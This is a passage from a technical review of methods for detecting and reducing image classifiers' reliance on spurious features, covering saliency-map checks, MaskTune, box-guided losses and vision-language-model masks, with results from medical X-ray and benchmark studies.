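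The validation data also mattered. In the main experiments, the link between view and disease was reversed in the validation set, as in the test set, and Viviano and colleagues used this validation set to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. When they gave the validation set the same link as the training set and fixed λ at 1, ActDiff scored 0.33 on the view shift, compared with 0.37 for standard training. The original λ was only slightly higher, at 1.6, so stopping at the right moment probably explains much of the original result.

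The hospital results held up better. With the unhelpful validation set, masked training scored 0.78, GradMask 0.74 and standard training 0.64, over five seeds. But the learning rates came from the original search, so these runs still had some help from shifted data.

The 2017 penalty's low score on the hospital shift is also hard to interpret. The search selected a strength of 0.0001, the smallest value in its range, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000. At that strength, the method is probably close to standard training, yet its AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.70 for standard training. Differences in training settings can evidently change AUC by more than the 0.03 to 0.07 that the other methods gained.

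These problems weaken the case for ActDiff more than the case against saliency overlap, because accuracy on the view shift rose without any improvement in the saliency maps, whatever the cause.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

The masks may have contained spurious features. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray are enough to identify the hospital, so a circle around the chest can't hide it. Masked training scored 0.90 without the hospital link and 0.77 with it, which suggests that the network could still identify the hospital from inside the circle or from the brightness of the shuffled edges. A network's saliency map can therefore overlap well with the mask even if the network is inaccurate on shifted data. But this doesn't explain how ActDiff gained so much accuracy on the view shift with no better overlap.

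The samples were small, and some results varied widely, with masked training having a standard deviation of 0.09 on the hospital shift and 0.16 on the view shift. Chance variation between seeds could explain the small differences on the hospital shift, but not ActDiff's rise from 0.20 to 0.68, where the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments cannot show whether accuracy and overlap would be more closely related with a much larger training set.

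The saliency maps may also have been unfaithful. Viviano and colleagues checked two other kinds: integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and occlusion, which blanks out one square of a 15-by-15 grid at a time. ActDiff's overlap on the view shift was no better with these, at 0.02 and 0.04, so the mismatch isn't limited to input gradients. All three could still miss a feature spread over the whole image, because blanking one square would leave it intact elsewhere. Settling this would have required changing only the view or hospital cues and observing the predictions.

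Viviano and colleagues suggest another reason. A filter that a network learns from tissue inside the mask can also respond to similar shapes outside it. The saliency map then highlights areas outside the mask, even though the network learned a useful feature.

### Masking X-rays to test what a classifier needs

Several newer studies hide part of the image and measure the effect, instead of relying on a saliency map. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect five conditions in PadChest X-rays. When they blacked out a box around the lungs in both training and test images, AUC was still at least 0.74 for every condition. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs identified only 2 of the 35 conditions that were present.

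Some of the remaining information could be medically relevant, since fluid around the lungs can show outside a mask. But the networks trained on images with the lungs masked out scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on NIH X-rays, so most of what they learned did not transfer.

Training on the lungs alone did not reliably help. Networks trained only on the box around the lungs scored 0.51 to 0.67 on full NIH images, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. The lung-only networks did better on just one condition, by 0.01. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), tight lung masks also reduced performance, while looser masks that kept some of the surroundings reduced it less.

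Sourget and colleagues also found that a saliency map can highlight the right region and still miss a possible problem. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the proportions of the optic disc at the back of the eye, but the disc's size alone is not a sign of the disease. The networks needed the disc, and the saliency maps highlighted it. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region in glaucoma images only, a network trained only on discs separated the two classes perfectly. Its output depended on size, and a map of locations cannot show whether a network uses the disc's size or its proportions.

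In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues hid regions that radiologists had marked as evidence of a disease. They tested a simple classifier built on features from a pretrained X-ray network.

| Change to the X-ray | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Black out the marked region | 6.3% |
| Black out a region of the same size in a corner | 0.9% |
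| Swap in another patient's X-ray with the same label | 17.7% |
| Swap in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label | 59.5% |

The classifier clearly used the image, but its answer seldom depended on the marked region. This is partly because some X-rays had several marked regions and the researchers hid only one at a time, but among X-rays with a single marked region, the figure was still only 7.4%. The disease was present in every X-ray in the blackout test, and this classifier also answered "yes" to 76.6% of images of pure noise, so an unchanged "yes" is weak evidence that it had found the disease elsewhere in the X-ray.

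In the same test, some vision-language models changed their answers more often, up to 33.5% of the time for MedGemma-1.5-4B. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so its answers never changed.

*Beyond Classification* (2026) describes a related test on breast ultrasound that uses a silhouette score. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when images of the same class form tight, separate clusters in the network's internal features. It was 0.751 for whole images, 0.631 for backgrounds alone and 0.250 for lesions alone. The backgrounds evidently carried a lot of information about the class, although some of it could have come from the outline of the removed lesion.

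### Can a saliency map reveal a spurious feature nobody suspected?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the spurious feature themselves. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where the person looking at the saliency map doesn't know which spurious feature to look for.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each training set. They then tested reliance directly by adding the feature to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as spurious if this moved more than 85% of those images to the linked class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

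They compared the maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The table shows results for input gradients and the tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
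| Spurious against normal network, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not, and slightly more for dogs. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network was using it. The maps were also unreliable for blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

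When an image had no tag, the map had nothing to highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same problem in a network that had learned to rely on a patch. When the network made a mistake on an image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause. Finding it required tracing the prediction back to the training images.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps from untagged images would not alert a user. Their similarity scores don't establish this, because by their own rule of thumb, two maps that score between 0.2 and 0.4 look only weakly alike. The maps did differ, but a user would normally have no map from a sound network to compare with.

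In a more direct test, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. For the classifier that relied on a spurious feature, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a saliency map, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious features. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, including the spurious one.

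An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had a similar result. The saliency maps clearly showed that a classifier was using the background to tell birds from dogs, yet users did not convincingly reject the classifier.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks that relied on a spurious feature and 100 that did not, all on images of simple shapes, then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. When the spurious feature was a small square, this classifier was correct about 80% of the time on saliency maps from networks not used in its training. It reached 84% on images from the class linked to the square, even when the square was missing. This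 shows that the maps contain the information, but extracting it required many networks whose reliance was already known, which someone checking a single X-ray classifier would not have.

Explanations have sometimes revealed that medical models rely on unexpected features. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examined a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans by editing regions of a scan and measuring how the prediction changed. In one benign case, half of the predicted risk came from two heart-monitor electrodes outside the body. An object on the skin is easy to recognise as irrelevant once an explanation highlights it, but a difference in blur or brightness inside the lungs would be much harder to spot.

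*Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier whose summary explanation for a whole disease class legibly showed an added text tag. After training with guidance, the text disappeared from the explanation. This suggests that the classifier relied less on the tag, but any test that judges a network by the explanation it was trained to change may overstate the improvement.

### Saliency maps as a warning of individual errors

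A saliency map that cannot identify the spurious feature might still help a doctor notice that a particular prediction is wrong. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that, in lung cancer classification, the regions LIME highlighted were mostly outside the lungs in every misclassified example.

A much larger test found that saliency maps did not dependably warn of classifier errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at the NIH, at Stanford and in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. They measured how strongly each explanation's saliency was concentrated on the chest, then calculated the AUC for using this measure to separate correct reports of disease from false ones.

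For the convolutional network, the AUC with Grad-CAM maps was 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence gave higher AUCs at all three sites (0.646, 0.607 and 0.685). LIME was no more reliable. Its AUC at Stanford was 0.411, so false reports tended to have saliency more concentrated on the chest than correct ones did.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that confident false reports come from strong apparent evidence of disease, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for correct reports. They attribute much of the better result in Hanoi to a different mix of diseases, because the score was close to chance within individual diseases at both the NIH and Hanoi.

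The change between hospitals also made the saliency maps harmful for detecting errors. At the NIH, after controlling for confidence, saliency concentrated on the chest was associated with slightly more errors. When Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector to the NIH data and used it in Hanoi, adding the saliency score lowered its performance by 0.023. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports of disease were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced the false share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

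## Masking the features a trained model already uses

Drawing masks takes work, and whoever draws them has to know which features are irrelevant. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, avoid both problems by taking the masks from the classifier's own saliency maps. Like Ross and colleagues' 2017 search for alternative explanations, the method blocks the features that a trained network already uses, so that further training has to lower the loss with others. It works as follows:

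1. Train a network in the standard way until it fits the training data.
2. For each training image, compute a saliency map for the class the network predicts, which may not be the true label. The maps come from xGradCAM, a fast variant of Grad-CAM.
3. Set a pixel to zero if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean score for that image.
4. Train the same network on the masked images, with their original labels, for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a low learning rate.

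The last step is short because it uses only masked images. With more epochs or a higher learning rate, the networks lost the features they had learned first. Some of those may be core features, which will be visible again in new images.

### Which pixels the rule hides

Here is an invented saliency map for a digit with a coloured square in the top-left corner. The three cells that score 5 lie on strokes of the digit.

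| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 2.33, so a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is 6.91, and the rule hides only the corner. With one standard deviation, the threshold would be 4.58 and the rule would hide the strokes too. With three, it would be 9.25 and the rule would hide nothing. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried all three multiples and preferred two, because the lower thresholds removed much of the image and the higher one removed very little.

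The rule hides only cells that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, and by Cantelli's inequality these are always fewer than a fifth of the cells. The MaskTune paper does not discuss this limit. If the square filled four of the 16 cells, each scoring 9, and the other twelve scored 1, the threshold would be 9.93 and the rule would hide nothing. MaskTune can therefore remove a small patch completely, but only part of a background that fills most of a photograph.

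### Digits, faces, birds and backgrounds

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first tested MaskTune on handwritten digits divided into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In training, 99% of the first class and 1% of the second had a small blue square in the corner. In the biased test set, every digit from 5 to 9 had the square and no digit from 0 to 4 did. MaskTune scored 98.3% on this set and 98.5% on ordinary digits. Masking a random window of each image instead gave 59.1% and 91.0%, so the position of the mask mattered. The black background probably also helped, since setting the square to zero would leave no visible hole.

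With two coloured squares, one round of masking gave 24.7% accuracy on the biased test, below the 50% expected from guessing. A second round, which added new masks to the old ones, raised accuracy to 97.0%. A user would not normally know how many rounds to run. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the training labels, but by then the masks also cover the core features. The researchers used a single round in their other experiments.

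One of these used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

| Test | Standard training | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2% | 78.0% |
| CelebA, average | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Corrected Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Corrected Waterbirds, average | 94.0% | 93.0% |
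| ImageNet-9, original photographs | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| ImageNet-9, backgrounds from the same class | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet-9, no background | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.2% |

The CelebA gain is very large for a method that uses no group labels, not even for validation. The best competing method under the same conditions reached 55.0% on the worst group.

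On a cleaned version of Waterbirds, the gain is only 5.6 points. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed pictures whose backgrounds contained another bird and relabelled land species listed as waterbirds. Standard training then reached 80.8% on the worst group, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported, although training settings may explain some of the difference. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same labelling error, which affects three species, to explain why two methods did better on a harder version of Waterbirds than on the original.

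On ImageNet-9, the drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a network depends on the background. The drop was 14.2 points with standard training and 12.5 with MaskTune, so most of the dependence remained. An earlier method in the same comparison reduced the drop to 8.7 points.

The ImageNet test measures whether MaskTune does harm when nobody has identified a spurious feature. Average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but accuracy on individual classes changed a lot. Accuracy on "projectile, missile" rose from 25% to 80%, for example, and since the average fell, other classes must have got worse. ImageNet has a separate class called "missile", so some of that gain may come from the model switching between two labels for the same object.

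### When the network already uses the core feature

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues support the method with a short proof that the final model is at least as complex as the initial one. They assume that training always returns the simplest model that fits the training data, and that the final model also fits this data. The first round of training could therefore have returned the final model, but it returned the initial one, which must then be at least as simple.

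But this doesn't mean it is more correct. A network could switch from relying on the lake to relying on the shape of the beak, or from the beak to the pattern of the reeds, and the proof covers both cases. Marty and colleagues observed the second kind of switch, from a relevant feature to a spurious one, when they gave networks more data.

MaskTune therefore helps only if the network learned the spurious feature first and the masked image still shows another feature that is enough to determine the label. If the network already relies on the bird, the mask covers the bird and leaves the lake, but the picture keeps the label "waterbird". Chang and colleagues trained networks *not* to predict "waterbird" on pictures like this.

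In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of an image have higher saliency in ordinary networks. On Waterbirds, average saliency was higher on the bird than on the background. Each Dominoes image joins a picture of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1, a spurious feature that goes with the label 90% of the time. On this dataset, average saliency was higher on the digit than on the vehicle.

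They also checked this by training on new images that combined the highlighted part of one image with the rest of another and kept the label of the highlighted part. This gave 88.4% worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation images, compared with 22.6% when they inverted the masks to treat the highlighted part as spurious. On Dominoes, the figures were 19.6% and 89.2%. MaskTune's assumption that the highlighted part is spurious was therefore right for Dominoes and wrong for Waterbirds.

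The assumption can also fail for individual images. In the patch experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep when the patch was missing, so a mask based on that heatmap would hide the sheep.

### Smaller gains in independent tests

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also reran MaskTune, which assumes that a trained network relies mostly on spurious features. On Dominoes, the network did rely on the spurious digit, yet worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% with standard training to 65.8%, possibly because the digit's half of the image is too large for the masking rule to hide. On MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs with misleading surroundings, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 66.3%, even though the network mostly relied on the animal. This rise is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 6.3 points.

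Their CelebA rerun gave 79.4%, close to the original result, but it used class-balanced data. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues) reports that balancing the classes can improve worst-group accuracy by itself, so the masks may account for only part of the result.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*. They chose the masking threshold by average accuracy on validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data, the only measure available to a user without group labels. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, or on the worst class for the last two datasets.

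| Dataset | Standard training | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even digits in two colours | 56.0% | 72.8% |
| Ten digits in ten colours | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 35.7% |
| CelebA, 15% of the training images | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| Human actions linked to scenes | 29.6% | 17.6% |
| 200 bird species, no known spurious feature | 16.7% | 10.0% |

MaskTune did worse than standard training on four of the six datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the poorer results on the ten digits and the human actions to masks that removed relevant features. In coloured digits, for example, any mask that hides the colour also hides the stroke.

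The results depended heavily on the threshold. On Waterbirds, the best threshold tried would have given about 54%, and the average across thresholds was 46.8%. Choosing by validation accuracy was therefore worse than choosing at random, probably because networks that still used the background scored well on the biased validation images. The networks were smaller than those in the 2022 paper and the Waterbirds labels were uncorrected, so the figures are not directly comparable with that paper's.

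More recent comparisons can overstate MaskTune's benefit. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group as 86.4%, 13.2 points above standard training. But that accuracy and its standard deviation are identical to the 2022 result on the corrected dataset, where the gain was 5.6 points. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also list 86.4%, beside 70.8% for standard training.

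MaskTune is at least quick to try. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues timed its extra training on Waterbirds at 6.5 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for a method that retrains the network with more weight on its earlier mistakes.

### Abstaining when two models disagree

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that the original network can help the system decide when to decline to answer. If the original and fine-tuned networks rely on different features, a disagreement between them suggests that those features no longer occur together.

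Suppose that cows and grass always appear together in training, and that a linear model scores an image for "cow" from two features, cow and grass, each 0 or 1. Among the models that fit the data, training produces the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 0.5 × cow + 0.5 × grass. Training with grass masked produces 1 × cow. Both models give a cow on grass a score of 1. The first gives 0.5 to both a cow on a beach and grass with no cow, while the second gives them 1 and 0. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove that, for linear models with enough features to fit the training data exactly, training with and without the mask leads to the same output on a new input only if the masked feature has the value that the other features would have predicted from the training data.

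The method multiplies the two networks' probabilities for a class and gives an answer only if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 produce an answer (0.81), but 0.9 and 0.5 do not (0.45). The threshold is set on validation data so that the desired share of inputs gets an answer.

The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong. One-sided prediction was the strongest rival method when the system could abstain.

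| Dataset | Share answered | One network's confidence | One-sided prediction | MaskTune pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100% | 9.58 | 9.74 | 8.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 6.52 | 4.67 | 4.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 3.86 | 4.27 | 3.68 |
| SVHN | 90% | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Cats and dogs | 100% | 5.72 | 5.93 | 4.83 |
| Cats and dogs | 90% | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.94 |

The pair was better than one network's confidence throughout, and about level with one-sided prediction at 90%. But it also made fewer errors when it answered every question, so some of its advantage may come from combining two networks, which often improves accuracy, rather than from better abstention. A pair of ordinary networks would have been a useful control. The datasets also have no planted spurious feature that changes between training and testing, so the experiment doesn't test the situation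 in the proof. If both networks still rely on the same background, they can agree on a wrong answer.

### Masked patches for fine-tuning large pretrained models

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model can make it less accurate on images unlike those it was fine-tuned on. CLIP classifies 63.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly without any training on them. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raises this to 75.9%, but lowers average accuracy from 48.7% to 44.2% on five shifted test sets, which include sketches, artworks and objects seen from unusual angles.

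Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, tried to prevent this loss with masks based on activation maps. They divided each image into patches, hid either those that contributed most to the label (usually the object) or those that contributed least (usually the context), and filled the gaps with patches from other images.

The altered image has no label. Instead, the fine-tuned model learns to give it the same internal representation as the original pretrained model does:

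L = cross-entropy on the original image + β · mean squared difference between f(x′) and f₀(x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, f is the model in training, f₀ is the frozen pretrained model, and β is 30. Suppose every red admiral butterfly in the training set sits on a flower. If the butterfly is hidden, a fine-tuned model might still respond to the flower as a sign of a red admiral. The pretrained model would not, so the second term penalises the difference between the two models. This avoids MaskTune's problem of keeping the label "butterfly" on a picture that no longer shows one.

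| Training | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.2% |
| Matching the pretrained model on unaltered images | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Object patches removed, no refilling | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| Random patches refilled from one other image | 77.6% | 52.7% |
| Context patches refilled from one other image | 77.2% | 52.6% |
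| Object patches refilled from one other image | 77.5% | 53.1% |

The full method beats ordinary fine-tuning by 8.9 points on the shifted sets. Matching the pretrained model, without any masks, accounts for 7.1 of those points. Refilling random patches adds 1.4, and using the activation map to choose the patches adds only 0.4 more.

Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, an existing technique that needs no masks, reached 52.4%. With a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches, averaging reached 63.0%, compared with 63.3% for the masked images.

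On photographs of dogs, cats and birds, a threshold that hid 39% of the image hid 65% of the animal, so the map's small effect isn't because it missed the objects altogether. The model's activation map fell mainly on the core feature, which is further evidence against MaskTune's assumption.

### Masking neurons instead of pixels

*NeuronTune* (2025) applies a similar idea inside the network. For each class, it compares a neuron's median activation on misclassified images with its median on correctly classified ones. It sets neurons that are more active on the mistakes to zero, then retrains the final layer on class-balanced data. Unlike a pixel mask, zeroing a neuron could also suppress a feature such as colour.

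The paper includes a control that applies the same balanced retraining without masking any neurons. The CelebA rerun of MaskTune lacked such a control. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Balanced retraining, no neurons masked | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Neurons chosen using training images | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Neurons chosen using held-out images | 92.2% | 83.1% |

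Masking the right neurons added 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.2 on CelebA. Choosing the neurons using training images made masking worse than balanced retraining alone on Waterbirds and only slightly better on CelebA. A network that has memorised its training set makes few mistakes on those images to learn from. The held-out Waterbirds images also have evenly split backgrounds, so they contain many more exceptions that reveal a spurious feature than a user's own data normally would.

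## Guiding larger image models with boxes and machine-made masks

Drawing a box around an object is much quicker than outlining it, but a box around a bird also contains leaves and sky. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether boxes are good enough for guiding models. They fine-tuned networks on COCO and PASCAL VOC, whose photographs often show several kinds of object at once. They compared four losses and four saliency methods, and applied the losses at different layers of the network.

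### A loss that accepts loose boxes

Let M be 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, and let A⁺ be the positive part of the saliency map for a class. The energy loss is

−Σ (M ⊙ A⁺) / Σ A⁺

where both sums run over all pixels. The fraction is the share of positive saliency that falls inside the box, so the loss reaches its minimum of −1 when all of it does.

An older alternative, the L1 loss, scales the map so that its highest value is 1, then averages the absolute difference between map and mask over all pixels. The loss is zero only when the map fills the whole box evenly.

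Suppose an image has 16 cells and a box covers six of them, three of which show the bird. If the map is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, the energy loss is already at its minimum of −1. The L1 loss is 3/16, or 0.19, and training can reduce it only by making the network respond to the leaves in the box. If a careless annotator draws the box over nine cells, the energy loss doesn't change, but the L1 loss doubles to 0.38.

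The experiments support this. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results with the energy loss hardly changed, while results with the L1 loss got much worse.

The energy loss also gave the best combination of classification accuracy and saliency inside the box, partly because it directly optimizes the second measure. The L1 loss usually scored best on intersection over union, which is higher when the saliency map fills the box.

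The energy loss does not penalise saliency on leaves inside the box. Yet when Rao and colleagues checked saliency against exact outlines for some of the VOC images, they found that this loss concentrated saliency on the object within the box more than the L1 loss did. This is probably because a filter that responds to leaves inside the box also responds to leaves outside it, where the loss does penalise saliency.

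The choice of network mattered too. B-cos networks, whose design allows an exact calculation of each pixel's contribution to the output, did best when guided at the input. One placed 71.7% of its positive saliency inside the boxes with an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for the best ordinary network. Guiding a B-cos network at a later layer often improved its input-level maps nearly as much and made training up to twice as fast.

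Boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, raised the share of saliency inside the box by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

### Opposite masks for the same photographs

Moving the maps does not guarantee better accuracy, so Rao and colleagues also used Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on the matching background. They drew boxes on a random 1% of the training images, or roughly 50. The network classified the bird in one task, with the inside of the box marked relevant, and the background in the other, with the outside marked relevant. The worst group in both tasks is waterbirds on land.

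| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Backgrounds, worst group | Backgrounds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

The two tasks have identical training labels because "waterbird" and "water" always occur together in the training data. Without guidance, the worst-group figures for the two tasks are therefore two ways of scoring the same behaviour, so they add up to 100%. The unguided network's answer matched the bird for 43.4% of waterbirds on land. Guidance towards the bird raised this to 56.1%, and guidance towards the background lowered it to 37.2%.

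This is unusually good evidence that the content of an annotation matters, because general smoothing would not push the same network in opposite directions depending on which side of the box is marked. But the effect is modest. On a two-way choice, 56.1% is little better than guessing, and overall accuracy on birds rose by only 2.5 points.

### A million masks from judgements about neurons

A box separates an object from its surroundings but doesn't identify which parts of the surroundings a network uses. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) aimed to mark both core and spurious regions at scale by asking people to judge neurons instead of photographs.

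They started with a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they picked the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to predicting it. Crowd workers looked at the five images that activated each neuron most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and voted on whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron's activation map then served as a soft mask on other images of that class.

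The workers judged 160 of 1,160 neurons spurious across 232 ImageNet classes. The masks can also test other classifiers. For the class "drake", adding noise to the region of any spurious feature cut a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding it to a core region cut accuracy by less than 5%.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images, using only about 50,000 crowd judgements. Workers found at least one spurious neuron for 357 classes, and for 15 classes all five neurons they checked were spurious. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one that probably responds to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "alpine ibex".

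In a second round, workers confirmed that the maps highlighted a consistent feature for 96.5% of core neurons and 86.8% of spurious ones. These checks covered only the 260 images that activated each neuron most, so masks on other images may be worse. The masks also cover only features that one network had learned, and Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues that have no location. Training with noise and a gradient penalty outside the core regions raised accuracy under such noise by 12 points without lowering it on clean images. This test favours the method because it uses the same kind of noise as the training.

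### Masks and verdicts from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can turn a word into a rough mask. Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, an undergraduate thesis, used the word "bird" and a list of background words to get a map of the bird in every Waterbirds training image. The method, R4RR, first trains a classifier on the labels alone, then adds a penalty

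λ Σ T log(T / S)

where T is the map from the vision-language model and S is the classifier's own activation map, both scaled to sum to 1. Suppose T puts 0.9 on the bird and 0.1 on the lake. If S puts 0.3 on the bird and 0.7 on the lake, the sum is 0.79. If S shifts to 0.7 and 0.3, it falls to 0.12.

On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% with standard training to 84.8%. This result is not comparable with the 56.1% that Rao and colleagues reached, because Yang had a map for every image and chose the best of 50 settings using a validation set with evenly split backgrounds. Rao and colleagues' validation images had the same perfect correlation between bird type and background as their training images.

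Yang also separated the effect of the maps from that of the training procedure. An earlier method, GALS, uses maps from a vision-language model to penalise input gradients. Worst-group accuracy was 40.9% with the GALS penalty and Yang's maps, 76.2% with Yang's procedure and the GALS maps, and 85.6% with Yang's procedure and maps. The order of training also mattered, as adding the penalty from the start gave only 63.4%.

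In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check saliency maps. They selected the training images on which a classifier was most confident, since spurious features often produce confident predictions, and grouped the positive saliency in each image into a few clusters. They gave GPT-4o the image, the clusters and a short human-written description of the class, and had it judge whether each cluster covered something relevant. They then used the rejected clusters as the mask for the 2017 gradient penalty.

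They tested this on knee X-rays with an "L" or "R" tag on 50% of the healthy training images and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points, with no loss of overall accuracy. Discarding images until the groups were the same size raised worst-group accuracy more, but lowered overall accuracy considerably.

Both methods treat the object as one region. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) instead used a language model to list the visible features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A segmentation model then located these features in each photograph, and the combined regions formed the mask. The features can include helpful context, such as water for a duck.

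They applied the masks to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. With Φ as the relevance of each patch, from 0 to 1, the explanation loss is

−0.5 · (mean of log Φ inside the mask) − 1.2 · (mean of log(1 − Φ) outside it)

Another term rewards the network for staying confident in the class it already predicts. Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. One transformer's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify.

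### Guidance from a second network

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, removed the outside source of masks altogether. Their method, ALIGN, alternates between training a classifier and training a small "masker" network, which outputs a soft mask M for each image. The masker's main loss is

(1 − [p(y | M ⊙ x) − p(y | (1 − M) ⊙ x)])²

The mask's loss is small when the classifier recognises the class from the region the mask keeps but not from the rest of the image. Two more terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then learns to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

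The formula can favor masks that select spurious features. Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 when shown only the lake and 0.30 when shown only the duck. A mask that selects the lake has a loss of (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12, while one that selects the duck has a loss of (1 + 0.65)² = 2.72. The masker would therefore learn to select the lake, and the classifier would then learn to concentrate on it. Unlike MaskTune, ALIGN tends to reinforce the features a network already uses, so it should help only if those features are mostly core.

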